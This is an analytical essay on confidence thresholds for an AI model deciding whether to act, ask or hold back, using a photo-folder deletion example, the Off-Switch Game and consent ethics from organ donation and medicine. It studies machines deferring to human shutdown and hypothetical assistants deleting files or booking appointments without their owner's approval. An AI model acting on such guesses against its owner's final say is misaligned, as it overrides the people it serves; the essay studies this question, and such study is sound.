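The formula can also show how a chosen threshold weighs the two errors against each other. A developer who picks a threshold of 95% because it sounds safe is treating a false attribution as 19 times as bad as a missed endorsement, and should check whether they agree with that ratio.

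If the assistant is well calibrated, a threshold of 0.90 means that the most doubtful deletions it makes each have a 10% chance of being unwanted. Fewer than 10% of all its deletions will be unwanted, because it will be surer about others. For example, if it is 90% sure of half its deletions and 98% sure of the rest, 6% will be unwanted.

Horvitz derived an equivalent threshold in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Horvitz assigned a value to each of the four outcomes instead of a penalty to each of the two errors. *F* is then how much worse acting is than not acting when the user doesn't want the action, and *M* is how much worse not acting is when they do.

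These values change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, which raises the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers it. A developer who sets one threshold for a whole product ignores these differences and the much larger one between deleting a file and renaming it.

### Adding the option to ask

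Suppose the assistant can also ask the owner, and the interruption causes a loss of *a*. Assume for now that the owner answers at once and is always right. Asking then always leads to the correct decision, so the loss from asking is *a* whatever the value of *p*.

Acting has a lower expected loss than asking when (1 − *p*)*F* < *a*, which means *p* > 1 − *a*/*F*. Holding back has a lower expected loss than asking when *pM* < *a*, which means *p* < *a*/*M*. The assistant should ask when *p* is between these two values.

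The threshold for acting doesn't depend on the harm of a missed endorsement, because the assistant is now choosing between acting and asking, and neither would miss an endorsement. The highest acceptable chance of a false attribution is *a*/*F*. If a wrong deletion is a hundred times as bad as an interruption, the assistant may delete without asking only when the chance of being wrong is below 1%.

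There is a range in which to ask only if *a*/*M* is less than 1 − *a*/*F*, which rearranges to

*a* < *FM*/(*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the expected loss from guessing when *p* is at the two-option threshold. Acting and holding back have equal expected losses there, and the expected loss from guessing is at its maximum. Asking is never worthwhile if the loss from asking is greater than this.

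In the photo case, suppose *F* is 100, *M* is 10 and *a* is 1. The assistant should keep the folder if *p* is below 0.10, delete it if *p* is above 0.99, and ask in between. Without the option to ask, the threshold for deleting would be 100/110, or about 0.91, so an assistant that was 95% sure would delete the folder. With that option, it should ask, because deleting at 95% has an expected loss of 5, compared with 1 for asking.

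Now suppose the folder holds old screenshots, so that *F* is 10 and *M* is 1, while the loss from asking a question is still 1. Asking is never the best option here, because that loss is above the limit of 10/11, or about 0.91. The assistant should delete the folder if *p* is above 0.91 and otherwise keep it.

In both cases one error is 10 times as bad as the other, and only the stakes differ. Making both errors worse by the same factor doesn't change the two-option threshold, but it makes an interruption minor by comparison, so the range of confidence in which to ask gets wider.

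| *F* | *M* | Threshold without asking | Hold back below | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.999 |

A threshold set by cost ratio alone can be wrong, because two decisions with the same ratio can need very different treatment. An assistant with a single threshold of 0.91 would ask too often about screenshots or too rarely about photos.

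The mathematics of declining to decide comes from pattern recognition, where a machine that can't tell whether a handwritten digit is a 1 or a 7 can leave it to a person. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described a rule under which the machine rejects a case whenever the probability of its most likely answer falls below a fixed threshold. No other rule rejects fewer cases at the same error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based model. The formulas above give Chow's rule when the two errors are equally bad. For example, if *F* and *M* are both 10 and asking has a penalty of 1, the assistant asks whenever its more probable answer is less than 90% likely.

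Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that his rule is no longer the best when the probabilities contain errors, as estimates from test data always do.

LookOut used both thresholds. It did nothing when a user probably didn't want its help, asked when it was unsure, and acted when it was confident. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the thresholds directly.

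It could also do less than it had planned. If LookOut couldn't work out which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. The photo assistant might similarly delete only exact duplicates. If that lowers *F* to 5 and *M* to 4, and a question still costs 1, the assistant can go ahead without asking at 80% confidence instead of 99%. (A deletion that the owner can reverse also has a lower *F*, which needs separate treatment.)

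### Late answers and careless ones

The owner in the photo case is on a flight and may not answer in time. Let *q* be the probability that they do, and suppose the assistant keeps the folder if no answer comes. The expected loss from asking is *a* + (1 − *q*)*pM*, because an unanswered question can still lead to a missed endorsement. The assistant should hold back when *p* is below *a*/(*qM*) and act when it is above (*F* − *a*)/(*F* + (1 − *q*)*M*).

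With the losses from the photo case and an even chance of a timely answer, the range of confidence in which the assistant should ask shrinks from 0.10–0.99 to 0.20–0.94. If the chance of a timely answer falls to 11%, asking is no longer worthwhile at any confidence, and the assistant should use the two-option threshold, acting above 0.91 and holding back below it.

The uncomfortable consequence is that the harder an owner is to reach, the less sure the assistant has to be before acting without them. A developer could get more automatic approvals by sending questions at bad times. Before accepting a lower threshold, it's worth checking what "in time" means. If the disk won't fill up until tomorrow, an answer in six hours is as good as one now, and the assistant can wait.

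The loss from asking a question also depends on when it arrives. Horvitz recorded how long people read an email before turning to scheduling, and found that this time increased with the length of the message, up to a point. LookOut used this to delay its offers until the user was likely to be ready. A question that would cause a loss of 1 in the middle of a paragraph might cause a much smaller loss a few minutes later.

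Careless answers do more damage than late ones. Suppose owners who endorse the deletion always say yes, but a fraction *h* of those who would object also say yes because they click without reading. The expected loss from asking is then *a* + *h*(1 − *p*)*F*. The assistant should hold back when *p* is below (*a* + *hF*)/(*M* + *hF*) and act when *p* is above 1 − *a*/((1 − *h*)*F*).

| How the owner answers (*F* = 100, *M* = 10, *a* = 1) | Hold back below | Act without asking above |
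|---|---|---|
| At once and correctly | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| In time only half the time | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| At once, but one objector in five says yes by reflex | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The threshold for acting hardly moves, but the threshold for holding back rises from 0.10 to 0.70. At *p* = 0.5, keeping the folder has an expected loss of 5. Asking has an expected loss of 11, made up of 1 for the interruption and 10 for careless approvals, because one question in ten leads to the deletion of photos that the owner wanted. So when the assistant thinks a deletion is as likely as not to be unwanted, it should hold back rather than ask, even though asking seems more careful.

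Frequent questions probably also make people more careless, as cookie banners have done, so each question makes the next answer less reliable. If a developer counts only the seconds an interruption takes, *a* will be too low and the AI will ask too often.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a similar choice in a more general form. A machine whose only aim is to do what is best for a person is considering an action, but it doesn't know the action's value to that person, *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the machine off.

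If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options. The machine carries out the action when *U* is positive, and the person stops it when *U* is negative. The machine's gain from waiting is the smaller of *pM* and (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the expected loss from its best guess. In the photo case, *U* is 10 if the owner endorses the deletion and −100 if not. At *p* = 0.9, the two quantities are 9 and 10, so the gain is 9. The gain shrinks as the machine becomes more confident, but it disappears only when the machine is certain.

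Waiting has no penalty in this game, so a machine that is 99.9% sure should still wait. It would then ask about almost everything, and people would stop reading the questions. Adding a penalty of 1 for each question restores the upper threshold of 0.99.

Human error weakens the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car already has the right goal and the child is a poor judge of whether the car is pursuing it.

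To make this precise, they assume that the machine's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². They write π for the probability that the person allows an action, which depends on *U*. The machine's gain from waiting is then

*σ*² × (average slope of π) − |*μ*| × (probability that the person overrules the machine)

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value to them rises. The first term is what the machine gains from the person's knowledge, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second term is what the machine would lose if the person overruled its best guess at random. So the more certain the machine is, the more reliable the person should be before it defers to them.

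How reassuring this is depends on the kind of mistakes people make. *The Off-Switch Game* uses a model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. The chance that a person allows an action is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more errors. With *β* at 10, an owner would wrongly refuse a welcome deletion 27% of the time but would allow an unwanted one only about once in 22,000 questions. Someone who clicks yes without reading would instead allow unwanted deletions, and would do so just as often when the photos are irreplaceable.

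*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes these assumptions about beliefs and errors as typically unrealistic, and works out what the machine should do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The answer depends on only five statistics. This general result is more useful to a developer who has measured how people answer.

A person may also have no right answer to give. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers people who can't rank their options, perhaps because they care about several things and haven't decided how to trade them off. If an owner wants both the photos and the space, asking forces a choice without revealing an existing preference. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more general reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn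 what the person actually prefers. Reflexive approval is an everyday example of the second problem.

A developer who wants an assistant to ask more often should raise *F* and leave the estimate of *p* alone. Anyone who checks the assistant's settings can then see why it asks more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated the alternative, which is to have the machine understate its confidence. The machine became more willing to defer, but beyond a certain point it was less useful to the person, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

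### Whether expected cost is the right measure

All these thresholds minimise expected loss, so a 1% chance of losing 100 counts as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 1. Many people would disagree, and some philosophers think it can be rational to disagree.

Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, describes someone choosing between music school and law school. Success as a musician is worth 10 to this person and has a 10% chance, while success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a 99% chance. Failure in either career is worth 0. Music has the higher expected value (1 versus 0.99), but a cautious person could reasonably choose law.

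Buchak's theory allows for this by giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. For a choice with two possible outcomes, it replaces the probability *p* of the better one with a smaller number *r*(*p*), such as *p*². Music is then worth 0.1 and law 0.98.

The same change applies to the photo case. If keeping the folder leaves the owner as they were, deleting it either gains *M* or loses *F*, and the assistant should delete when *r*(*p*) is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). Buchak suggests that the most cautious reasonable person cares about the worse half of the outcomes around five times as much as the better half, though she calls this very speculative. Setting *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5 comes close to this ratio.

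| Cost ratio | Threshold from expected cost | Threshold for a very cautious person | Cost ratio that would give the cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 23 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 248 |

So even extreme caution has about the same effect as multiplying the cost ratio by 2.5 or 3. That is a real difference, but two sensible people could easily disagree by more than that about how bad it is to lose a folder of photos.

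Caution also makes the assistant less willing to ask. In the photo case, the confidence needed to act without asking rises from 0.99 to 0.996, and the confidence below which the assistant holds back rises from 0.10 to 0.40. Asking is certain to interrupt the owner but may bring no benefit, so a very cautious owner would often prefer the assistant to keep the folder without asking.

An assistant on a new laptop doesn't know how cautious its owner is. Buchak's Risk Principle, which first appeared in *Taking risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2017), is that someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Buchak's example is a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but can fix the belts and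 arrive late without asking, even if every passenger would have preferred to take the risk.

In the 2019 paper, Buchak says she doesn't know why the driver's passengers could complain about an unapproved risk but not about a missed benefit. By July 2026 she had an explanation, according to ANU School of Philosophy's *'Taking Risks for Others', a succesful Jack Smart Lecture* (2026). She argued that choosing for one person under risk is closely connected to dividing benefits among several people.

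*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a survey of the debate, describes an earlier version of this idea, in which a person's possible future selves are like separate people and the worst-off have the strongest claim. One difficulty, the survey points out, is that if concern for the worst-off future self justifies caution when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, it seems to justify caution even when we know they like taking risks. Buchak (2026) proposes a single framework for both known and unknown attitudes.

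Others question whether caution is the right default. The survey reports Lisa Hecht's argument that taking a risk for someone can be permissible when it gives them a chance of rising to a minimally decent life. An assistant whose unemployed owner is out of reach might see a job interview slot that will be gone in an hour. Booking the slot could cause some embarrassment, but an owner who lost the job because the assistant was cautious would have a fair complaint. An expected-cost calculation clearly favors booking here, because *M* is very large.

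People don't consistently choose more cautiously for others than for themselves, which makes it less convincing to defend Buchak's principle by saying that it also fits our considered practices. The survey cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu (2020) that found shifts towards caution in some contexts and towards risk in others. This doesn't refute the principle, because people may be choosing badly.

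Knowing someone's attitude to risk may also not settle the matter. According to the survey, Luc Bovens thinks that a person choosing for others may reasonably be more cautious than those others would be, because the chooser would be responsible for bad outcomes. The survey also raises the opposite possibility, that a cautious person might be happy to have someone more daring act for them, as when people hire a negotiator who is bolder than they are.

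I find the reply from repeated decisions the most persuasive. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma distinguishes between an AI that stands in for its user and one that stands in for a designer or regulator, who can control the choices of many such systems. From the user's point of view, an AI may reasonably be cautious, or should at least have a setting for caution. But Thoma argues that across a very large number of choices, minimising expected loss almost certainly gives a better overall result. Buchak similarly accepts that repeating a gamble reduces the risk and makes people's attitudes to risk matter less.

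Suppose an assistant is 95% sure about each of 1,000 deletions, with *F* at 100 and *M* at 10. A very cautious person deciding on just one of these deletions would keep the folder, because their threshold is 0.96. But if the assistant makes all 1,000 deletions, about 950 will gain 10 each and about 50 will lose 100 each, for a net gain of about 4,500. The result would be a net loss only if at least 91 deletions were unwanted, which is extremely unlikely if the errors are independent.

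If the assistant has misunderstood what its owner cares about, it could be wrong about hundreds of folders at once. The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. If all 1,000 folders belong to one person, that person gets both the gains and the losses. But if they belong to 1,000 different people, around 50 of them lose photos they wanted and get no benefit from the disk space the other 950 gain.

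So expected cost is a reasonable guide to small, frequent decisions for the same person, as long as the assistant's errors don't all come from the same misunderstanding. For a rare decision that could seriously harm one person, Buchak's default seems better to me, and a developer can apply it by multiplying the cost ratio by about three. That adjustment accounts only for the owner's unknown attitude to risk. It is a separate moral question whether acting without someone's approval is a wrong that should make *F* larger still.

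An owner can also remove some of the uncertainty by stating how cautious the assistant should be. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) contrasts agents that copy their users' attitudes to risk with agents whose attitudes developers set or tightly limit. LookOut's adjustable thresholds were an early way of giving users this choice. A similar setting for the photo assistant would require only one question at installation, and the answer would apply to every folder after that.

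## Deciding whether acting without endorsement is the worse error

Two errors can do the same amount of harm without being equally wrong. Suppose an owner would lose as much from the mistaken deletion of a photo folder as from a disk that stays full. Many people would still call the deletion worse, because it destroys something that belongs to the owner, while keeping the folder only fails to help. If they are right, *F*, the loss from a false attribution, should include the wrong done to the owner as well as the lost photos, and the threshold for acting should rise.

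Philosophers have argued about the same question in organ donation for decades. Many people die without having said whether they wanted to donate, so somebody has to guess. Taking organs from a person who objected is a false attribution, and leaving the organs of a person who wanted to donate is a missed endorsement. Under an opt-in policy, people count as donors only if they register, while under an opt-out policy, or presumed consent, they count as donors unless they register an objection. Austria, France, Poland and Spain have opt-out policies.

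### The Fewer Mistakes Argument

Gill (2004), in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation*, argues that the two errors are equally bad and that presuming consent would therefore be a moral improvement on the American opt-in system. Zambrano (2021), in *Fewer Mistakes and Presumed Consent*, calls this the Fewer Mistakes Argument. It has five steps:

1. Respecting the autonomy of people who can no longer decide means treating their bodies as they wished.
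2. Removing organs against a person's wishes is no worse than failing to remove organs that a person wished to give.
3. So the policy that frustrates the fewest wishes shows the most respect for autonomy.
4. Most people wish to donate, so presuming consent frustrates fewer wishes than presuming refusal.
5. So presuming consent shows more respect for autonomy.

The first step relies on a distinction between two models of respect, which MacKay describes in *Opt-out and consent* (2015) before criticising the argument. On the non-interference model, nobody may interfere with a person's body without explicit permission. On the respect-for-wishes model, others should treat the body as the person wants. Gill accepts the non-interference model for people who can still decide. But a hospital has to do something with a dead body, and if the person never authorised anything, every option would violate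 the non-interference model.

Suppose 100 people die with organs suitable for transplant. None of them registered a view, and 70 wished to donate. Presuming consent leads to 30 mistaken removals, while presuming refusal leads to 70 mistaken omissions. If the errors are equally bad, presuming consent is better. The policies tie if a mistaken removal is 70/30, or about 2.33, times as bad as a mistaken omission. That ratio corresponds to a threshold of 0.70, so this is the usual threshold calculation applied to a whole population.

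Registration changes the result. Suppose that 80% of the objectors would register under an opt-out policy, because they feel strongly, but only 40% of the willing donors would register under an opt-in policy. Presuming consent then leads to 6 mistaken removals and presuming refusal to 42 mistaken omissions, so the policies are equally bad if a mistaken removal is 7 times as bad as a mistaken omission. An easy way to object makes presuming consent defensible even for someone who thinks a mistaken removal is several times worse. A prominent "never delete my photos" setting would likewise make it defensible for an AI assistant to presume consent to deletion, if the owners who care most find the setting.

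Presuming consent already involves a view about how the two errors compare. Govert den Hartogh's *Can consent be presumed?* (2011) describes the usual reason for presuming it, which is that someone who registered no objection more probably consented than not. That reason sets the threshold at 0.50, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that they are.

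Even if Gill is right about organs, the argument doesn't justify deleting the photo folder. The folder's owner is alive, able to decide, and out of reach for only a few hours. Gill applies the non-interference model to people who can decide, at least for decisions about their bodies. The argument would fit better if the owner had died and the assistant had to choose between deleting the photos and passing them to relatives.

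### A right not to have organs taken

Robert Veatch and Lainie Ross reject the second step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation of Human Organs*, they argue that people have a right to stop others from taking their organs, but no right to make anyone take them. On this view, the 30 mistaken removals violate people's rights, while the 70 mistaken omissions only fail to carry out people's wishes.

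This asymmetry is a good reason to give false attribution more weight, but it doesn't determine how much more. If 70 in 100 people wish to donate, presuming refusal is better only if a mistaken removal counts more than 2.33 times as much as a mistaken omission. If 90 in 100 wish to donate, it has to count more than 9 times as much. Anyone who would support an opt-in policy no matter how many people wish to donate is giving false attribution unlimited weight.

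The asymmetry is also weaker for an assistant than for a hospital. Nobody can demand that a surgeon use their kidneys for a transplant, but an owner who installs software to manage a disk can reasonably complain if the disk is always full. The owner would usually complain that the assistant should have asked, however, and only rarely that it should have acted on a guess.

Critics have attacked the asymmetry on several grounds. Den Hartogh argues in *Respect for autonomy in systems of postmortem organ procurement* (2019) that Veatch and Ross misunderstand consent, what respect for autonomy requires, and the role of relatives. Relatives make many of the actual decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly every country with a transplant programme allows hospitals to take organs from someone who left no instructions, as long as the family agrees or doesn't refuse. Japan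 was the last major exception, until 2010. If taking organs without the dead person's own consent violates a right, then opt-in countries violate it too. An opt-in policy would also cause fewer than the 70 omissions in the example, because families can allow donation.

Others deny that the dead have any rights to violate. Hol (2025), in *Ethics and metaphysics of cadaveric organ conscription for transplantation*, argues that dead bodies are mere things, without interests or rights. Lukow, in *The ethical significance of consent to postmortem organ retrieval*, concludes that supporters of opt-in policies have the burden of proof. These positions don't help an assistant whose owner is alive. A living person's rights over their property are much less controversial, so the case for extra weight is stronger for photos than for organs in this respect.

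### Asking before it is too late

MacKay objects that Gill answers the wrong question. Gill asks how to treat someone who is already brain-dead, but governments set up donor registers for people who are alive and competent, and could ask them. MacKay thinks that respect for autonomy requires asking in advance when asking isn't unreasonably burdensome, there is a real possibility that someone will have to make the decision, and the choice is likely to matter to the person.

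In one of MacKay's examples, Dr Herrera is planning surgery on a new patient, Kim, who may need a blood transfusion while unconscious. Quite a few people in the area are Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbids transfusions. Herrera could wait and estimate from local figures that Kim would probably accept blood. MacKay thinks Herrera has a duty to ask her before the operation, and it is hard to disagree, since asking takes a minute.

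The photo assistant meets the same conditions. Disks fill up regularly, people care about their photos, and the assistant could ask during installation, "If the disk is full and I can't reach you, may I delete old photos?" If the developer leaves out this question and later defends a deletion by saying that the owner was on a flight, the developer is partly to blame for the assistant having to guess. The conditions also limit the duty to ask in advance, since asking about every kind of file would take up a lot of the owner's time on decisions that may never arise.

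Failing to ask in advance still leaves the question of what to do afterwards. MacKay allows doctors to take organs without consent if the person cannot consent now or later and had expressed a clear preference for donating. The photo owner can consent after landing, so the assistant would have to wait under a similar rule.

Zambrano finds MacKay's objection unconvincing but rejects Gill's conclusion, arguing that the main premise of the Fewer Mistakes Argument is false. A developer who wants to give the two errors equal weight therefore can't rely on the argument just because MacKay's objection fails.

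### Emergency treatment

Gill and the philosopher T. M. Wilkinson reply to the rights argument with an example from ordinary medicine. Hardly anyone thinks doctors should stop giving emergency treatment to unconscious patients, although some of those patients would have refused it.

Suppose 99 in 100 unconscious patients would accept a transfusion, and the doctors can't tell who the exception is. Treating everyone gives one patient an unwanted transfusion, while treating nobody withholds a wanted one from 99. Treating everyone is therefore better unless giving an unwanted transfusion is more than 99 times as bad as withholding a wanted one. In general, if it is right to act when a share *p* of people would endorse the action, then acting without endorsement can be at most *p*/(1 − *p*) times as bad as failing to take an action the person would endorse. So anyone who approves of emergency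 treatment has already accepted a limit on how bad it is to act on a false attribution of endorsement.

The limit applies to how bad each error is overall, including the harm it does, so it allows a larger moral weight on acting without endorsement than it first appears to. Withholding a wanted transfusion may kill someone. If death is 10 times as harmful as an unwanted transfusion, the moral weight on acting without endorsement could be as high as 990 before it became wrong to treat everyone. Emergency treatment is therefore compatible with a very large weight, though not an unlimited one.

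The patient's case also differs from the photo case because she may die before she can answer, while the owner can answer after landing. That difference matters more than the numbers. Doctors also don't rely on probabilities when they have something better, such as an advance directive. If the patient left one that refuses blood, MacKay notes, they should follow it before trying to work out what she would have wanted.

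Emergency treatment may not rely on predicted endorsement. Den Hartogh's *In the best interests of the deceased* (2011) describes emergency decisions as ones that doctors should make in the patient's best interests. If that is the whole explanation, emergency treatment shows that a large enough benefit can justify acting without consent, but not whether a good prediction of endorsement can.

An example from Enoch suggests that best interests aren't the whole explanation. Two unconscious patients need transfusions, and neither has consented or refused. Surviving would be equally good for both, but one is a Christian Scientist who is deeply committed, on religious grounds, to refusing blood. Enoch is unsure whether the doctors should withhold the transfusion from the Christian Scientist, but is confident that the two cases differ morally. Best interests can't account for that difference, and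 the obvious explanation is that only one of the patients would have agreed to the transfusion.

### Respected values and the final say

Enoch separates two things people want when they ask others to respect their autonomy. They want to live by their own deep commitments, which he calls nonalienation, and to have the final say over certain matters, which he calls sovereignty. A parent at dinner asks for the salt, and a daughter worried about the parent's health refuses to pass it. Nobody's deep commitments are at stake, but the parent should still have the final say about the salt.

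Hypothetical consent can show that an action fits someone's commitments, but it can't give them the final say, because they haven't said anything. Acting without endorsement is therefore a different kind of error from failing to take an action the person would have endorsed.

| What the assistant does | The owner's values | The owner's final say |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes, and the owner would have objected (false attribution) | Damaged, if the photos matter deeply | Taken away |
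| Keeps the folder, and the owner would have agreed (missed endorsement) | Usually intact | Intact, because the owner can still delete it |
| Deletes, and the owner would have agreed (correct attribution) | Intact | Possibly taken away |

Failing to act when a person would have endorsed the action can seriously harm what they value if acting later can't repair the loss, as when a patient who wanted to live dies untreated. But it rarely takes the final decision away from them. An assistant that refused a direct order to delete the folder would take that decision away, much as the daughter with the salt did, but refusing an order is a different failure from not acting on a guess.

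The last row is a problem for any calculation that assigns correct decisions a loss of zero. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which an absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. If you borrow the book because you predict that the colleague would say yes, your prediction is correct, but the colleague still minds what you did.

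To measure how many owners want a folder deleted but want to be asked first, testers can ask each owner "Should the assistant delete this folder?" and "Should the assistant delete this folder without asking you?" The second question measures endorsement of what the assistant is about to do. If 90 in 100 owners say yes to the first question and 60 to the second, an assistant that always deletes without asking acts against the wishes of 40 owners, not just the 10 who said no to the first question.

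How much the final say matters depends on the decision. Enoch thinks it matters so much for sex that hypothetical consent is never enough, while for an unconscious patient it no longer matters in the same way. Decisions about a folder of photos fall somewhere in between. Most people would probably mind less if an assistant deleted a screenshot than if it deleted a message from someone who has since died, even if it guessed correctly that they would agree to both.

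### Who bears the cost of a misread signal

People can have the final say only if others can tell when they have given it. In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (2019), Bolinger imagines that Arnold asks Beth, a surgeon, for an optional operation. If operating were permissible only when Arnold truly wanted it, Beth would be taking a moral risk, because Arnold may be insincere or mistaken about his own wishes, and she might reasonably decline. Consent solves this problem by letting Arnold take on the risk, so Beth hasn't wronged him if he later finds that he never wanted the operation.

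Consent can do this only if Beth can observe it. Bolinger therefore argues that communicating consent is normally enough to give permission, even if the person didn't intend to consent. Someone who tells a flatmate to feel free to borrow the car for the weekend can't complain when the car is gone, even if they said it without thinking.

Because people can consent by accident on this view, Bolinger restricts which behaviour counts as consent. The *publicity* condition requires that most people in the community know the behaviour communicates consent and can expect others to know it. The *burdens* condition requires that people can avoid the behaviour without undue burden.

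Leaving a folder unopened for three years meets neither condition. Hardly anyone regards it as permission to delete the folder, and users could avoid it only by opening every folder on the disk from time to time. Turning on a setting labelled "delete photos I haven't opened for three years" meets both conditions, as long as the setting is off by default.

Silence usually fails as consent too. Some supporters of opt-out policies for organ donation say that people who don't register an objection have consented, if the government clearly told them how it would interpret their silence. MacKay replies that people must also understand what they were told, and cites a survey in which only 28% of Europeans, and 19% of people in Austria, which has an opt-out policy, knew their own country's rules on donation and transplantation. Bolinger requires less understanding from each individual, since a visitor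 who raises a hand at an auction without knowing the custom has still placed a bid, unless the auctioneer can tell that she is confused. But the publicity condition requires most people to know the convention, so silence in Austria would fail that condition as well. Explaining in an assistant's terms of service how it interprets silence would have the same problem, because almost nobody reads them.

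In another of Bolinger's examples, a nurse gives a doctor a consent form and says he saw the patient sign it. There has been a mix-up, and the patient never signed. The doctor had excellent evidence and isn't to blame for operating, but she has still wronged the patient and owes compensation. Bolinger compares this to losing a sensible bet, where the loser still owes the money.

An assistant that predicts a person's endorsement from their past behaviour is in the doctor's position. It may have excellent evidence, but the person did nothing to communicate consent, so they shouldn't bear the loss when the prediction is wrong. This is as true at 99% confidence as at 70%. With a higher threshold, fewer people have a claim to compensation, but each claim is just as strong.

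The assistant can't pay compensation, so the company that built or deployed it has to. That would also improve the company's incentives. A developer that never pays for a wrong deletion will be tempted to set a low threshold, because fewer questions make the product more pleasant to use. However, money compensates for some losses better than others, and it can't replace the only photographs of someone's childhood.

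Bolinger also thinks that weak evidence isn't good enough when stronger evidence is easy to get and mistakes would be serious and fall mainly on the other person. Friendly behaviour, for example, is some evidence that a person would welcome a sexual advance, but relying on it is wrong when one could ask. If a folder is irreplaceable and its owner can be reached, an assistant should therefore ask before acting, even if it has many hints that the owner would approve.

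### Equal weight, extra weight and an absolute bar

These arguments support different thresholds, which are easiest to compare using the same two cases. In the photo case, *F* is again 100 and *M*, the loss from a missed endorsement, is 10. In the emergency, an unconscious patient needs a transfusion, and both errors are far worse. Suppose *F* and *M* are each 100,000, so that giving blood to someone who would refuse it is as bad as letting someone die who wanted to live. That is a generous assumption in favour of holding back.

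Gill's argument is based on counting frustrated wishes. In the crude version of equal weight, every frustrated wish counts the same, so the threshold is 0.50 for both the photos and the transfusion. An assistant that was 60% sure the person would endorse deleting the photos would delete them. This is hard to accept, because losing your photos is much worse than having a full disk for another day. A more careful version counts the harms but adds nothing for the wrong of acting without endorsement. It gives a threshold of 0.91 for the photos and 0.50 for the transfusion.

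If acting without endorsement is worse because it violates the rights of someone who objects, that wrong occurs only when the prediction is mistaken, so the developer should multiply *F*. Counting each false attribution three times raises the photo threshold to 300/310, or about 0.97.

If the wrong consists in taking away the final say, it occurs whenever the assistant acts without asking, even when the prediction is correct. Let *w* be the size of this wrong. Acting then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F* + *w*, while holding back still has an expected loss of *pM*. The assistant should act when

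*p* > (*F* + *w*)/(*F* + *M*)

If *w* is 5, the photo threshold is 105/110, or about 0.95. If *w* is 10, the threshold is 1, and the assistant should never delete the folder without asking. In general, the assistant should never act without asking when *w* is at least as large as *M*, because even a correct guess would then do at least as much wrong as good.

| Position | Photo folder | Transfusion |
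|---|---|---|
| Every frustrated wish counts the same | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the harms count | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Each false attribution counts three times | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Acting unasked is a wrong of size 5 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Acting unasked is a wrong of size 10 | Never act unasked | 0.50 |
| Absolute bar on acting unasked | Never act unasked | Never act unasked |

A transfusion is a more serious intrusion than a deletion, so *w* should probably be larger for the patient. But even if *w* is 90,000, the threshold is only 0.95, so doctors who expect 99 in 100 such patients to agree should still give the transfusion. Only the absolute bar would require doctors to let the patient die, which is a good reason to reject it as a general rule.

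The fixed wrong matches common opinion best. It explains why people accept unrequested transfusions but would be annoyed by an assistant that correctly guessed they didn't need some old photos. When the owner is reachable, acting is better than asking only if (1 − *p*)*F* + *w* is less than *a*, the loss from a question. If *w* is at least as large as *a*, the assistant should always ask, however confident it is. So a developer who thinks an unrequested deletion wrongs the owner even slightly more than an interruption would bother them doesn't need a confidence threshold while the owner can answer.

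Nobody knows how to measure *w*. Owners could state how much they would pay to have the final say over a kind of file, but their answers would probably vary a lot with the wording of the question. A rough estimate still seems better than leaving *w* out, which amounts to setting it to zero.

### Absolute bars when no prediction is certain

Some people will still want an absolute bar on certain actions. Such a bar is easy to follow if it forbids acting without a recorded yes, because the developer can check whether there was one. It is much harder to apply if it forbids ever acting against a person's wishes, because no prediction of those wishes is certain.

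Frank Jackson and Michael Smith examined this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose it is wrong to kill an innocent person, whatever the benefit, but permissible to shoot someone who is trying to commit murder. The person with the gun is fairly sure, but not certain, that the skier intends to kill.

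A rule could forbid the shot if there is any chance that the skier is innocent. A similar rule for assistants would forbid every deletion, including those the owner approved, because a yes can come from a careless click or a stolen password. Giving a false attribution infinite weight has the same effect. As *F* grows, the required probability, *F*/(*F* + *M*), approaches 1, and no honest estimate is high enough. Infinite weight also makes a 1% risk as bad as a 40% risk, since both have an infinite expected loss. An assistant that had to delete one of two folders to keep the laptop running would have no reason to choose the safer one.

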